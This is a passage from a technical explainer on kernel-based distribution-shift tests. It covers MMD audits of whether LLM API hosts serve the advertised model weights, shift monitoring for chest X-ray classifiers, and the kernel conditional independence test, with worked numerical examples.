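No term in the sum is negative, so differences at two prompts can't cancel out. In the invented hospital example, the test on Y missed the changes in readmissions because they went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

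Two completions from the same model are comparable only if they share a prompt, so the auditor collects several completions of each prompt. Continuous inputs, such as a patient's blood pressure, rarely repeat exactly, so the kernel conditional independence test uses regression instead.

### The Hamming kernel

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

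k̃(y,y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = yᵢ′}

Shorter completions get a padding token at the end. Suppose one prompt produced these three-token completions:

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| yes it is | no it is |
| yes it was | no it was |
| well it is | no that is |

"Yes it is" and "yes it was" agree in two positions, and "yes it was" and "well it is" agree in one. The three pairs within the reference sample have similarities 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.667. The pairs within the endpoint's sample also average 1.667. The similarities of the nine pairs between the samples add up to 11, an average of 1.222. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is 1.667 + 1.667 − 2 × 1.222, or 0.889.

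The mean embedding under this kernel is a list of token frequencies, one for each token at each position. The biased MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the endpoint's list and the reference's, here 1.778. The first position contributes 1.556, because the endpoint always starts with "no" and the reference never does. The second contributes 0.222, and the third contributes nothing.

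The kernel is not characteristic because it captures only the token frequencies at each position. Suppose one model answers "yes it is" and "no it was" equally often, while another answers "yes it was" and "no it is" equally often. Both models have the same token frequencies at every position, so the Hamming MMD between them is zero and the test cannot distinguish them, even with more data.

Gao and colleagues compared it with two universal, and therefore characteristic, kernels. The one-hot kernel equals 1 when two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts the runs of tokens that two completions share, wherever they occur. "Yes it is" and "no it is" share "it", "is" and "it is", so their similarity is 3.

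### How much power ten completions per prompt give

In the main power study, Gao and colleagues prompted the model with 25 random 100-character passages from Wikipedia in five languages. They sampled continuations of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. The reference was the full-precision model, with 32-bit weights, and the alternatives were versions with 16-, 8- or 4-bit weights and a watermarked version. With an average of ten completions per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level.

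The median hides large differences between models. The table gives the power in percent for six of them at the same sample size.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

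Gao and colleagues estimated p-values by drawing 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference model alone and counting how often the MMD between a pair matched or exceeded the observed one. This requires many samples from the reference model. A permutation test doesn't, and it had similar power in a smaller check.

The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected a sampling temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 in at least 97% of runs.

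### Why the kernel with a blind spot won

The Hamming kernel cannot detect some differences however large the sample, yet it had more power than both universal kernels against every alternative except the 16-bit weights. This is because the number of possible outcomes is so large: Llama-3 has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵⁶ combinations of one of 25 prompts with a 50-token completion. The one-hot kernel provides information only when two completions are identical. In the small example above, all six completions are different, so the one-hot estimate is zero for the real labelling and every relabelling, and the p-value is 1. Even if a model had only 10,000 equally likely completions of a prompt, ten draws would contain a repeat less than 0.5% of the time.

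Every pair of completions of the same prompt gives the Hamming kernel some information. Quantising or watermarking a model slightly changes the frequencies of many tokens at many positions, and these differences add up.

The gap between the kernels depends on how much completions vary. On the Wikipedia task, the Hamming test detected a 4-bit model 93% of the time and the one-hot test 5% of the time. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems where identical answers are more likely, the detection rates were 100% and 77%. The gap also widened as completions grew from 1 to 50 tokens, with 250 completions per model, because the Hamming and all-substrings tests lost much less power than the others. Gao and colleagues ran only 20 simulations per setting for the all-substrings kernel, instead of 100, because it was so slow.

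The 16-bit weights differ from the 32-bit weights in ways that position-by-position frequencies barely capture, so the Hamming test's power rose only slowly with sample size, while other tests eventually detected every case. A universal kernel is therefore the better choice for an auditor who can collect many samples and cares about such small differences.

### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that hosted four Llama models. Commercial endpoints return text instead of tokens, so they compared completions character by character. For Llama-3 8B, this lowered the test's power to detect the 4-bit version from 93% to 38%. Using five times as many completions raised it to 100%.

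Since a host could reasonably use either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, the null hypothesis was that the endpoint matched one of the two. The auditors tested the endpoint against each reference and rejected the null hypothesis only if both p-values were below 0.01. If the endpoint serves one of the references, the test against that reference rejects at most 1% of the time, so the chance that both tests reject is also at most 1%. The auditors repeated each audit on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the runs rejected. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

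Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Amazon and Perplexity accounted for four each, Groq for two and Fireworks for one. The estimated distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the published weights was 0.03, about the same as the distance between those weights and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 20 passes are weaker evidence because the audit can miss 8-bit weights. It always caught 4-bit weights, but it caught 8-bit weights in only 0% and 12% of runs for the two 8B models, compared with 100% and 92% for the two 70B models. An 8B endpoint that passed could easily have been running 8-bit weights. Every Together AI endpoint passed, and Gao and colleagues disclose that Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded the company.

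### A different distribution can be just as good

A failed audit does not show that the endpoint's model is worse. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B failed, yet it solved 68% of the HumanEval problems, against 67% for the 32-bit weights. Groq's version also failed and solved 26%. The 16-bit weights, which pass the audit, solved 39%. Across pairs of implementations, the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy difference, and the direction of the difference varied. Gao and colleagues suggest inspecting the completions by hand when the MMD is large, which is most useful for tasks that can't be scored automatically.

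A test can reject an endpoint because of a trivial difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the Hamming test rejected one Mistral endpoint in 100% of runs. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each completion, which moved every later character by one position and removed nearly all the matches. When they put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%. An all-substrings kernel would be much less sensitive to this shift because it would still match the shared runs of characters.

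For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues' own test takes one completion from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each completion by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, rather than comparing strings. If the models are the same, the endpoint's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. With the same number of API calls, this test detected 4-bit Gemma better than the Hamming test, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

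System prompts, the instructions that a host places before the user's text, often without saying so, create a larger problem. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five models with unchanged weights and varied only the system prompt, which was a single space, a short sentence or a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. The Hamming test rejected in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test in 8. A system prompt changes the distribution of completions, so the null hypothesis of Gao and colleagues was false in those runs, although Wang, Zhao and colleagues count the rejections as false positives. The rejections are mistakes only if the auditor takes them as evidence about the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) concludes more generally that an honest endpoint can serve the right model under many settings, so a comparison with one reference deployment confuses legitimate choices with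 substitution. The 32-bit and 16-bit references cover only a small part of that range.

### Testing which tool a model picks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues looked for a feature of a model's output that depends much more on the weights than on the prompt. Many language models now act as agents that call external software tools. Each of 20 templates gives the model a request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that do the same job under different names, for example `create_event` and `schedule_meeting`. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools, records which one the model calls, and repeats this 50 times per template.

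The kernel equals 1 when two calls come from the same template and pick the same tool, and 0 otherwise. This one-hot kernel had no power on 50-token completions, but it works here because each template has only about four to six possible outcomes, including "no call" and "malformed call", so outcomes often repeat. The kernel is also characteristic on this small set, and the statistic is again a sum of squared differences, here between the two models' tool frequencies. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the labels "reference" and "endpoint" separately within each template. Shuffling across templates would produce samples with unequal numbers of calls per template, which never occur in the real design.

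Among 36 open-weight models, the test rejected all 630 pairs of different models and none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. In the system-prompt experiment, it rejected in 1 of 15 cases. It rejected two of nine commercial endpoints, while the Hamming test rejected eight. Five of the nine reported more prompt tokens than the auditors had sent, a sign of a hidden system prompt, and the tool test accepted four of those five. Nobody outside the companies knows what the endpoints were running, so these disagreements don't show which test was right.

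The tool test's robustness to system prompts also reduces its sensitivity somewhat. It accepted a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B that both text-based tests rejected. An agent framework's instructions still caused it to reject two of six unchanged models, so it isn't fully robust. Wang, Zhao and colleagues state that a rejection does not prove substitution or misconduct.

### Substituting only some of the requests

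A dishonest host could send a cheaper model's answers to only a fraction ε of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and writes the endpoint's distribution as Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where R is the cheaper model. Mean embeddings mix in the same proportions, so μ_Q − μ_P = ε(μ_R − μ_P), and

MMD²(P,Q) = ε² MMD²(P,R).

Replacing 10% of the answers produces only 1% of the MMD² of a full substitution, so detecting it takes roughly 100 times as many completions. The tool test's results follow the same pattern. The test rejected when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o in 60% of the answers, but accepted at 50%.

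### Log-probabilities and shared seeds

Sampling noise is the main reason text-based tests need so many completions. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, and these carry much more information than one sampled token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" to two endpoints, or to one endpoint at two different times, and request one token of output each time. They average each token's log-probabilities, which vary slightly between identical requests, then take the mean absolute difference between the two lists of averages and run a permutation test.

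They made 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by a single step of fine-tuning. They scored each method by the probability that its test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. The log-probability method scored 0.915 and the Hamming test 0.670. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 with the Hamming test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log-probabilities. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, they flagged 37 suspected changes. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware or software, and none of the companies they contacted confirmed a change.

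*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) holds the sampling noise fixed as well as the prompt, whereas the design of Gao and colleagues fixes only the prompt. A common way to sample a token is to add random noise to each candidate token's score and pick the highest total. A number called the seed determines all of the noise. An auditor who has the weights, the seed and the sampling code can therefore recompute which token the host should have picked, and measure how far the total for the host's actual token falls below the highest total. Numerical differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, but more than 98% of tokens agree between honest runs. The method separated 4-bit weights from the reference almost perfectly within 300 output tokens.

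This method works only for open-weight models, and the host has to accept seeds. At temperature 0 the model always picks its top-scoring token, so no seed is needed, but a dishonest host could then serve the genuine model only to requests at that temperature. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting in November 2025 to check five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference and Silicon Flow's to an 8-bit one, as both companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. Karvonen and colleagues interpret high scores as a sign of a different configuration rather than a worse model.

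## Chest X-ray monitoring: a detected shift is not always a harmful one

In the audit of language-model hosts, one endpoint failed the test but solved as many programming problems as the published weights. Similarly, an alarm from a monitor on a hospital's image classifier doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is performing worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of shift. An MMD test checks only whether a shift is detectable, meaning that the monitored data differ from the reference data by more than chance. A shift is task-relevant if it affects the classifier's outputs, and harmful if a stated measure of performance gets worse.

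Badea and colleagues studied two public classifiers of the same design, one trained on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays and the other on MIMIC-CXR, without changing their weights. The classifiers had to recognise five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, in images from a third collection. The researchers altered 2,000 of these images in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a covered centre, at three strengths each. With two classifiers, this gave 60 cases.

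Each classifier turns an image into a representation of 1,024 numbers. Its final layer turns this representation into logits, one score per finding, which a fixed formula converts to probabilities. One monitor applied MMD to the first 64 principal components of the representation, and the other applied it to the five logits. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 monitored ones, approximated MMD with 256 random Fourier features and used 999 permutations.

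### Changes that the final layer ignores

The final layer is linear. If h is an image's representation, the logits are

z = Wh + b,

where W has one row of weights per finding and b is a list of constants. The null space of W is the set of changes δ for which Wδ = 0. Adding such a change to the representation gives

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + Wδ + b = Wh + b,

so every logit, probability and decision stays the same. Here W has five independent rows and 1,024 columns, which leaves a null space of 1,019 dimensions. To turn any direction v into a task-null one, subtract the part that the final layer responds to:

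v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when the rows of W are independent.

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers and the model computes a single logit from it, with W = (2, 1) and b = −3. For v = (5, 0), Wv = 10 and WWᵀ = 5, so subtracting (2, 1) × 10/5 = (4, 2) from v gives v_null = (1, −2). The table shows three patients before and after adding 3v_null = (3, −6) to their representations.

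| Patient | Before | After | Logit, before and after | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (4, −4) | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | (0, 1) | (3, −5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| C | (2, 1) | (5, −5) | 2 | 0.88 |

Every point moves a distance of 6.7, so an MMD test on the representation would detect the change with a modest number of patients. The logits do not change, so there is no shift for an MMD test on them to detect. Moving every point by (0.4, 0.2) instead, a distance of only 0.45, raises every logit by 1. The size of a shift in the representation therefore does not reliably indicate its effect on the outputs.

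Badea and colleagues applied this construction to the real classifiers. They took the direction in which the reference representations vary most, removed the part that affects the outputs, and added the remainder to the representation of every monitored image at three sizes. The strictest version preserved all 18 outputs of the released final layer, including those they did not otherwise study. The largest change in any output was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The representation monitor flagged all six changes (three sizes in two classifiers), and the output monitor flagged none. The MMD values, from 0.04 to 0.74, were within the range that the altered images produced, so the result does not depend on implausibly large changes.

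The representation monitor was correct in these six cases, because the distribution of the representation had changed. However, it uses only 64 of the 1,024 dimensions, so it can miss changes in the others. When Badea and colleagues chose a task-null change outside those 64, the monitor flagged none of six cases.

A task-null change can still be worth knowing about. *ViM* (2022) notes that the null-space part of a representation has no effect on classification but helps to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) uses that part to reject images from classes the network never learned, and its method beat several but not all of the dedicated outlier detectors it was tested against. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes how the ViM method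 turns information lost on the way to the logits into one extra "virtual" logit, which is large for unfamiliar inputs. A change is also task-null only for a particular final layer, so it may begin to affect predictions if a developer retrains that layer or adds an output.

### Alarms on the altered images

Across the 60 cases with altered images, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% and the output monitor in 52%. At the lowest alteration strength, the rates were 90% and 45%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests per classifier, about the number expected at a 5% significance level.

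The geometry of the final layer explains part of the gap. For a typical alteration, about 13% of the squared change in an image's representation lay in the five dimensions that affect the logits, and about 87% lay in the null space. Only 0.5% of a change in a random direction would have been in those five dimensions, so the alterations affected the outputs far more than random changes would have.

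But the outputs may have shifted without the output monitor detecting it. In the benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, MMD detected the fewest shifts when it ran on class probabilities, and the output monitor may have the same weakness. Badea and colleagues also ran a task-aligned control, which makes the smallest change to the representation that adds a constant to every logit. The output monitor flagged only three of the six changes made this way, while the representation monitor flagged five.

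They then repeated the study with two other network designs, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS. The representation monitor again flagged altered images in nearly all cases (57 of 60, against 36 for the output monitor). The task-null result was also the same, with the representation monitor flagging six changes and the output monitor none. The task-aligned result reversed. The output monitor flagged the four larger changes and the representation monitor flagged none, so neither monitor is always more sensitive.

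### Which signals predicted the harm

Whether a shift is harmful depends on the performance measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Calibration error is the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. AUC, a measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. F1, computed at a fixed decision threshold, combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.

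The same shift can worsen some of these measures and leave others unchanged. Suppose three patients have predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the third has the disease. A change in the images raises the predictions to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 because the second patient is now a false positive. The AUC stays at 1 because the order of the patients has not changed.

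Badea and colleagues tested how well each unlabelled signal predicted the loss on each measure. For each signal, they fitted a line relating it to the loss, using data from nine of the ten kinds of alteration in one classifier, then used that line to predict the loss for the tenth kind in the other classifier. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average loss in the fitting data. A value below 1 means the signal predicted the loss better than the baseline did.

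| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD, probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means, logits | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD, logits | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Difference in means, representation | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD, representation | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
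| Difference in means, pixels | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The Brier score was the primary outcome. After correction for 18 comparisons, only the two differences in means on the outputs and MMD on the probabilities beat both the baseline and a second baseline based on the strength of the alteration. The representation monitor's MMD, which had raised the most alarms, did worse than the baseline. Keeping more principal components made it more sensitive but no better at predicting the loss.

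The order reverses for AUC and F1, with MMD on the representation ranking first. For AUC, MMD on the probabilities or the logits does almost as well, and Badea and colleagues ran no significance tests for these outcomes. The difference in mean probabilities does badly on AUC, probably for the reason in the three-patient example: a uniform rise in the predictions changes their mean a lot without changing the order of the patients. It does well on the Brier score partly because both quantities are computed from the same probabilities. Calibration error improved in 22 of the 60 cases.

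The study's protocol required an average AUC of at least 0.75, but the two original classifiers reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol had no rule for what to do if both failed, so Badea and colleagues kept them, disclosed the decision and made no claim about clinical use. The task-null result follows from algebra and does not depend on the classifier's quality, but the rankings in the table might depend on it. With the two newer networks (AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772), the difference in mean probabilities was again the best predictor of Brier loss, but the representation signals now also beat the baseline.

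The shifts were also synthetic. Software altered every image in a batch in the same way, while the patients and disease rates stayed the same. Real shifts combine changes in images, patients and disease rates.

### The arrival of COVID-19

In an earlier study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined a naturally occurring shift in 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both periods forward in time. The MMD test used a 512-number summary of each image together with the 14 outputs of a classifier.

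When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the classifier's average AUC barely changed, but the MMD test detected both the arrival and the end of the first wave, with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect a change in the data. This is compatible with Badea and colleagues' caution that such a change is poor evidence of a fall in performance.

The stable AUC is only limited evidence that the shift was harmless. The classifier's 14 findings did not include COVID-19, so the AUC could not reflect a failure to recognise the new disease. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect labels extracted this way. Averaging over 14 findings can also hide a loss on one of them. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the aggregate scores changed by less than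 3%, while F1 for individual findings changed more.

The MMD results have their own weaknesses. Kore and colleagues did not correct for running the test many times. The test's sensitivity also varied without an obvious reason. With 4,000 images per sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. With 500 images, it did not detect even large increases in the share of men.

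Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied one tumour classifier to tissue images from five hospitals. Images from two of the hospitals, which used different scanners, had MMD scores about 25 times the ordinary variation among the other three. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at one of the two and rose slightly at the other. The classifier's confidence, measured by how far its probabilities lay from 0.5, also fell at the first and rose at the second. Confidence therefore looks promising as a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, but the evidence amounts to two cases because each site's 20 batches came from a single hospital.

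### Estimating performance without labels

The alternative is to monitor accuracy directly, but the true diagnoses often arrive weeks late or never. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that without target labels, even complete knowledge of the source distribution and the distribution of the target's inputs is not enough to identify accuracy on the target, unless some assumption about the shift determines the target's P(Y|X).

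In the invented readmission example, 30% of patients at the source hospital and 35% at the target are frequent emergency visitors. If this is a covariate shift, the target's readmission rate is 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.1, or 17%. If it is the label shift from the earlier table, the rate is 32%. The unlabelled records are the same in both cases, but a model that predicts that nobody is readmitted would be right 83% of the time in the first and 68% in the second.

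Practical methods rely on an assumption that may not hold. Garg and colleagues' method assumes that confidence relates to correctness in the same way in both datasets. If a classifier is right on 80% of source images, the analyst finds the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 80% of source images. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 65% of target images, its estimated accuracy on the target dataset is 65%. In their experiments, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

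Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested this and related methods on chest X-rays. The accuracy estimates were off by 0.007 on average between images from the same source, and by about 0.05 between different hospital collections. When they changed how common the disease was, every method failed on some measures. They recommend running shift detection alongside the estimates, since these are reliable only under some kinds of shift.

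Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give a clearer example, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, customers actually use the service less. In another, a failed database join records zero activity for half of them. Both lower the recorded activity. Reweighting the labelled data to match the new inputs estimated the model's F1 to within 0.01 in the first simulation, but was off by 0.16 in the second, where assuming no change would have been off by only 0.09. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, propose another estimator for tabular data that also assumes covariate shift.

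Another approach is an alarm meant to ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier's last layer to represent a range of plausible classifiers instead of one. On each new batch, the method samples some of these classifiers and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main predictions. The alarm goes off if that rate is unusually high compared with batches of familiar data.

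With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, where classifiers are known to do worse, this alarm fired 74% of the time, compared with 5% for MMD with a deep kernel. In hospital records where death predictions stayed accurate over the years, the alarm usually did not fire. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the shift, and the results can vary widely between runs. On a heart-disease dataset with 50 patients, the detection rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

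### General alarms and performance alarms

A reasonable objection to MMD monitoring is that staff will learn to ignore alarms that rarely matter. The task-null control shows that such alarms can occur even when no prediction has changed. Defenders of MMD monitoring reply that a general alarm, often called an omnibus test, can reveal problems that no one thought to monitor. Examples include COVID-19 and the bucket of unusual product collections in the Trendyol data.

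Kore and colleagues add that input monitoring can help keep performance checks accurate. Suppose a triage model gives false alarms for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month to match its usual patient mix. The measured false-alarm rate is 9.2%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2% until someone notices the change and adjusts the sample.

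Performance alarms detect what the hospital cares about, but they require labels or strong assumptions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate hypothesis tests for a change in the data and for a fall in performance. The null hypothesis of the performance test is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which clinicians choose in advance. To detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80% with 80% power at the 5% level, a hospital needs about 700 labelled cases from each period when τ is zero, and about 2,000 when τ is 2 percentage points. Average performance can also hide a loss confined to a subgroup of patients. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for monitoring after deployment.

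Badea and colleagues recommend using both kinds of alarm and responding differently to each. If only the representation has shifted, staff should check the scanners, the image processing and the mix of patients. They should recalibrate or withdraw the classifier only with further evidence, such as a change in its outputs or delayed labels that confirm a loss of performance, or under a rule that the hospital set in advance.

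## How the kernel conditional independence test works

An MMD alarm does not show whether P(Y|X) has changed, so a hospital needs a different test for outcome shift. Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, proposed a general test of whether two variables are still dependent once a third is known. They built it for causal discovery, which uses conditional independences to infer which variables influence which others. When the test is used to detect outcome shift, the two variables are the outcome Y and the domain indicator D, and the third is X. The null hypothesis is that Y is independent of D given X, meaning no outcome shift.

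### Comparing outcomes within each value of X

If X takes only a few values, the problem is easy. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, point out that testing conditional independence then reduces to ordinary independence testing. In the invented readmission example, a patient either is or isn't a frequent emergency visitor, so the analyst can shuffle D separately within each group and combine the two tests. The tool-choice audit of language models used this method, with the prompt template as X.

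Within a group, the dependence between D and a yes-or-no outcome is a single number. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with features x comes from the target, and let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the readmission rates of such patients at the source and the target. Then

Cov(Y, D | X = x) = e(x) · (1 − e(x)) · (p₁(x) − p₀(x)).

This conditional covariance is zero when the two rates agree. It is also zero when only one hospital has patients of that kind.

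The method fails for a continuous feature because few values occur more than once. Each group then contains one patient, so there is nothing to shuffle and the p-value is always 1. Binning groups similar values, but covariate shift within a bin can then look like outcome shift. Suppose a risk score x runs from 0 to 1 and a patient's probability of readmission equals x at both hospitals, so there is no outcome shift. The source has mostly low scores, with density 2(1 − x), and the target has mostly high ones, with density 2x. Among patients with scores below 0.5, the readmission rate is 22% at the source and 33% at the target, because the target's patients have higher scores within that bin. With ten bins, the gap in the lowest one falls to about 2 percentage points, but each bin holds fewer patients. Ten bins for each of 27 features would make 10²⁷ cells.

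A test for continuous X therefore has to borrow information from patients with similar but not identical features. KCI does this by regression.

### Residuals that should not co-vary

Partial correlation is the linear version of this idea. The analyst fits linear regressions of Y on X and of D on X, then checks whether their residuals are correlated. A target patient whose stay is longer than predicted from X, and a source patient whose stay is shorter, both count as evidence of an outcome shift. When all the variables are jointly Gaussian, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. In general it isn't, because outcomes can depend nonlinearly on features, and a shift can change the spread of outcomes without changing their mean.

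He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, prove a version that covers every case. Y is independent of D given X if and only if

E[ w(X) · (f(Y) − E[f(Y)|X]) · (g(D) − E[g(D)|X]) ] = 0

for all functions f, g and w with finite mean squares. The function f selects an aspect of the outcome, such as its mean or its spread, and w selects a region of X. D takes only two values, so every function of it has the form a + bD, and the analyst needs only the residual D − e(X). If Y is also a yes-or-no variable, the only choice left is w.

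The criterion requires the residuals to be uncorrelated, which is weaker than requiring them to be independent. Shah and Peters give an example in which two variables each equal X times their own independent noise. The variables are independent given X, but both residuals tend to be large when X is far from zero, so testing the residuals for independence would wrongly suggest that the variables are dependent given X.

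### Conditional mean embeddings

No analyst can check every function f, so KCI uses the kernel's feature map φ, as MMD does. The conditional mean embedding of Y given X = x is

μ(x) = E[ φ(Y) | X = x ],

the average feature vector of the outcomes of patients with features x. An ordinary mean embedding represents a whole distribution as one point, and a conditional mean embedding gives one such point for each x. If Y is a yes-or-no variable and the kernel is linear, so that φ(y) = y, then μ(x) is just the readmission rate at x.

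Kernel ridge regression estimates μ(x) as a weighted sum of the observed feature vectors, Σᵢ βᵢ(x) φ(yᵢ). The weights are

β(x) = (L + εI)⁻¹ ℓ(x),

where L is the matrix of similarities between every pair of patients' features, ℓ(x) is the list of similarities between x and each patient, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small positive number called the ridge parameter. For example, take two patients with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, and ε = 0.1. The estimate at x = 0 is then 0.87 φ(y₁) + 0.07 φ(y₂). Most of the weight goes to the patient at 0, a little goes to the neighbour, and the ridge pulls the total slightly below 1.

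The residual of patient i is φ(yᵢ) minus the estimate at xᵢ. One matrix produces all the residuals at once:

R = I − L(L + εI)⁻¹ = ε(L + εI)⁻¹.

If K_Y is the matrix of similarities between outcomes, then R K_Y R contains the inner products between the outcome residuals of every pair of patients. R K_D R contains the corresponding inner products for the domain indicator. As in MMD, the analyst never has to write down φ.

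### The statistic

KCI multiplies these two matrices entry by entry, weights each entry by a kernel on X, and adds up the result:

T = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ,xⱼ) · (R K_Y R)ᵢⱼ · (R K_D R)ᵢⱼ

Here n is the total number of source and target records. With linear kernels on Y and D, each patient contributes the product of their outcome and domain residuals. T adds up k(xᵢ,xⱼ) times the products for patients i and j. It is large when patients with similar features have products of the same sign, which happens when outcomes in some region of X are consistently higher or lower at the target than at the source.

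*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula above, apart from details of centring and scaling. Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied the kernel on X into the kernel on one of the tested variables before the regression, and wrote the statistic as the trace of a product of two residual matrices, divided by n. Their procedure also regresses the features of X on X itself, which can only add error because the true answer is known. The two forms would agree if the regressions were perfect.

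In that limit, T/n estimates the population quantity, KCI. With a yes-or-no outcome and linear kernels on Y and D, it is

KCI = E[ k(X,X′) · c(X) · c(X′) ],

where c(x) is the conditional covariance above, and X and X′ are independent draws. The table gives c(x) and KCI for the four changes at the target hospital considered earlier, with equal numbers of records from each hospital and a kernel on X that is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise.

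| Change at the target hospital | c(x), frequent visitors | c(x), other patients | Average of c(X) | KCI × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome shift only | 0.025 | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.56 |
| Label shift only | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 6.8 |
| Outcome shift that cancels out overall | 0.0175 | −0.0075 | 0 | 0.55 |

The MMD on the pair (X,Y) is positive in all four rows. KCI is zero in the first row, the pure covariate shift, so it distinguishes that case from the other three.

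### Six patients by hand

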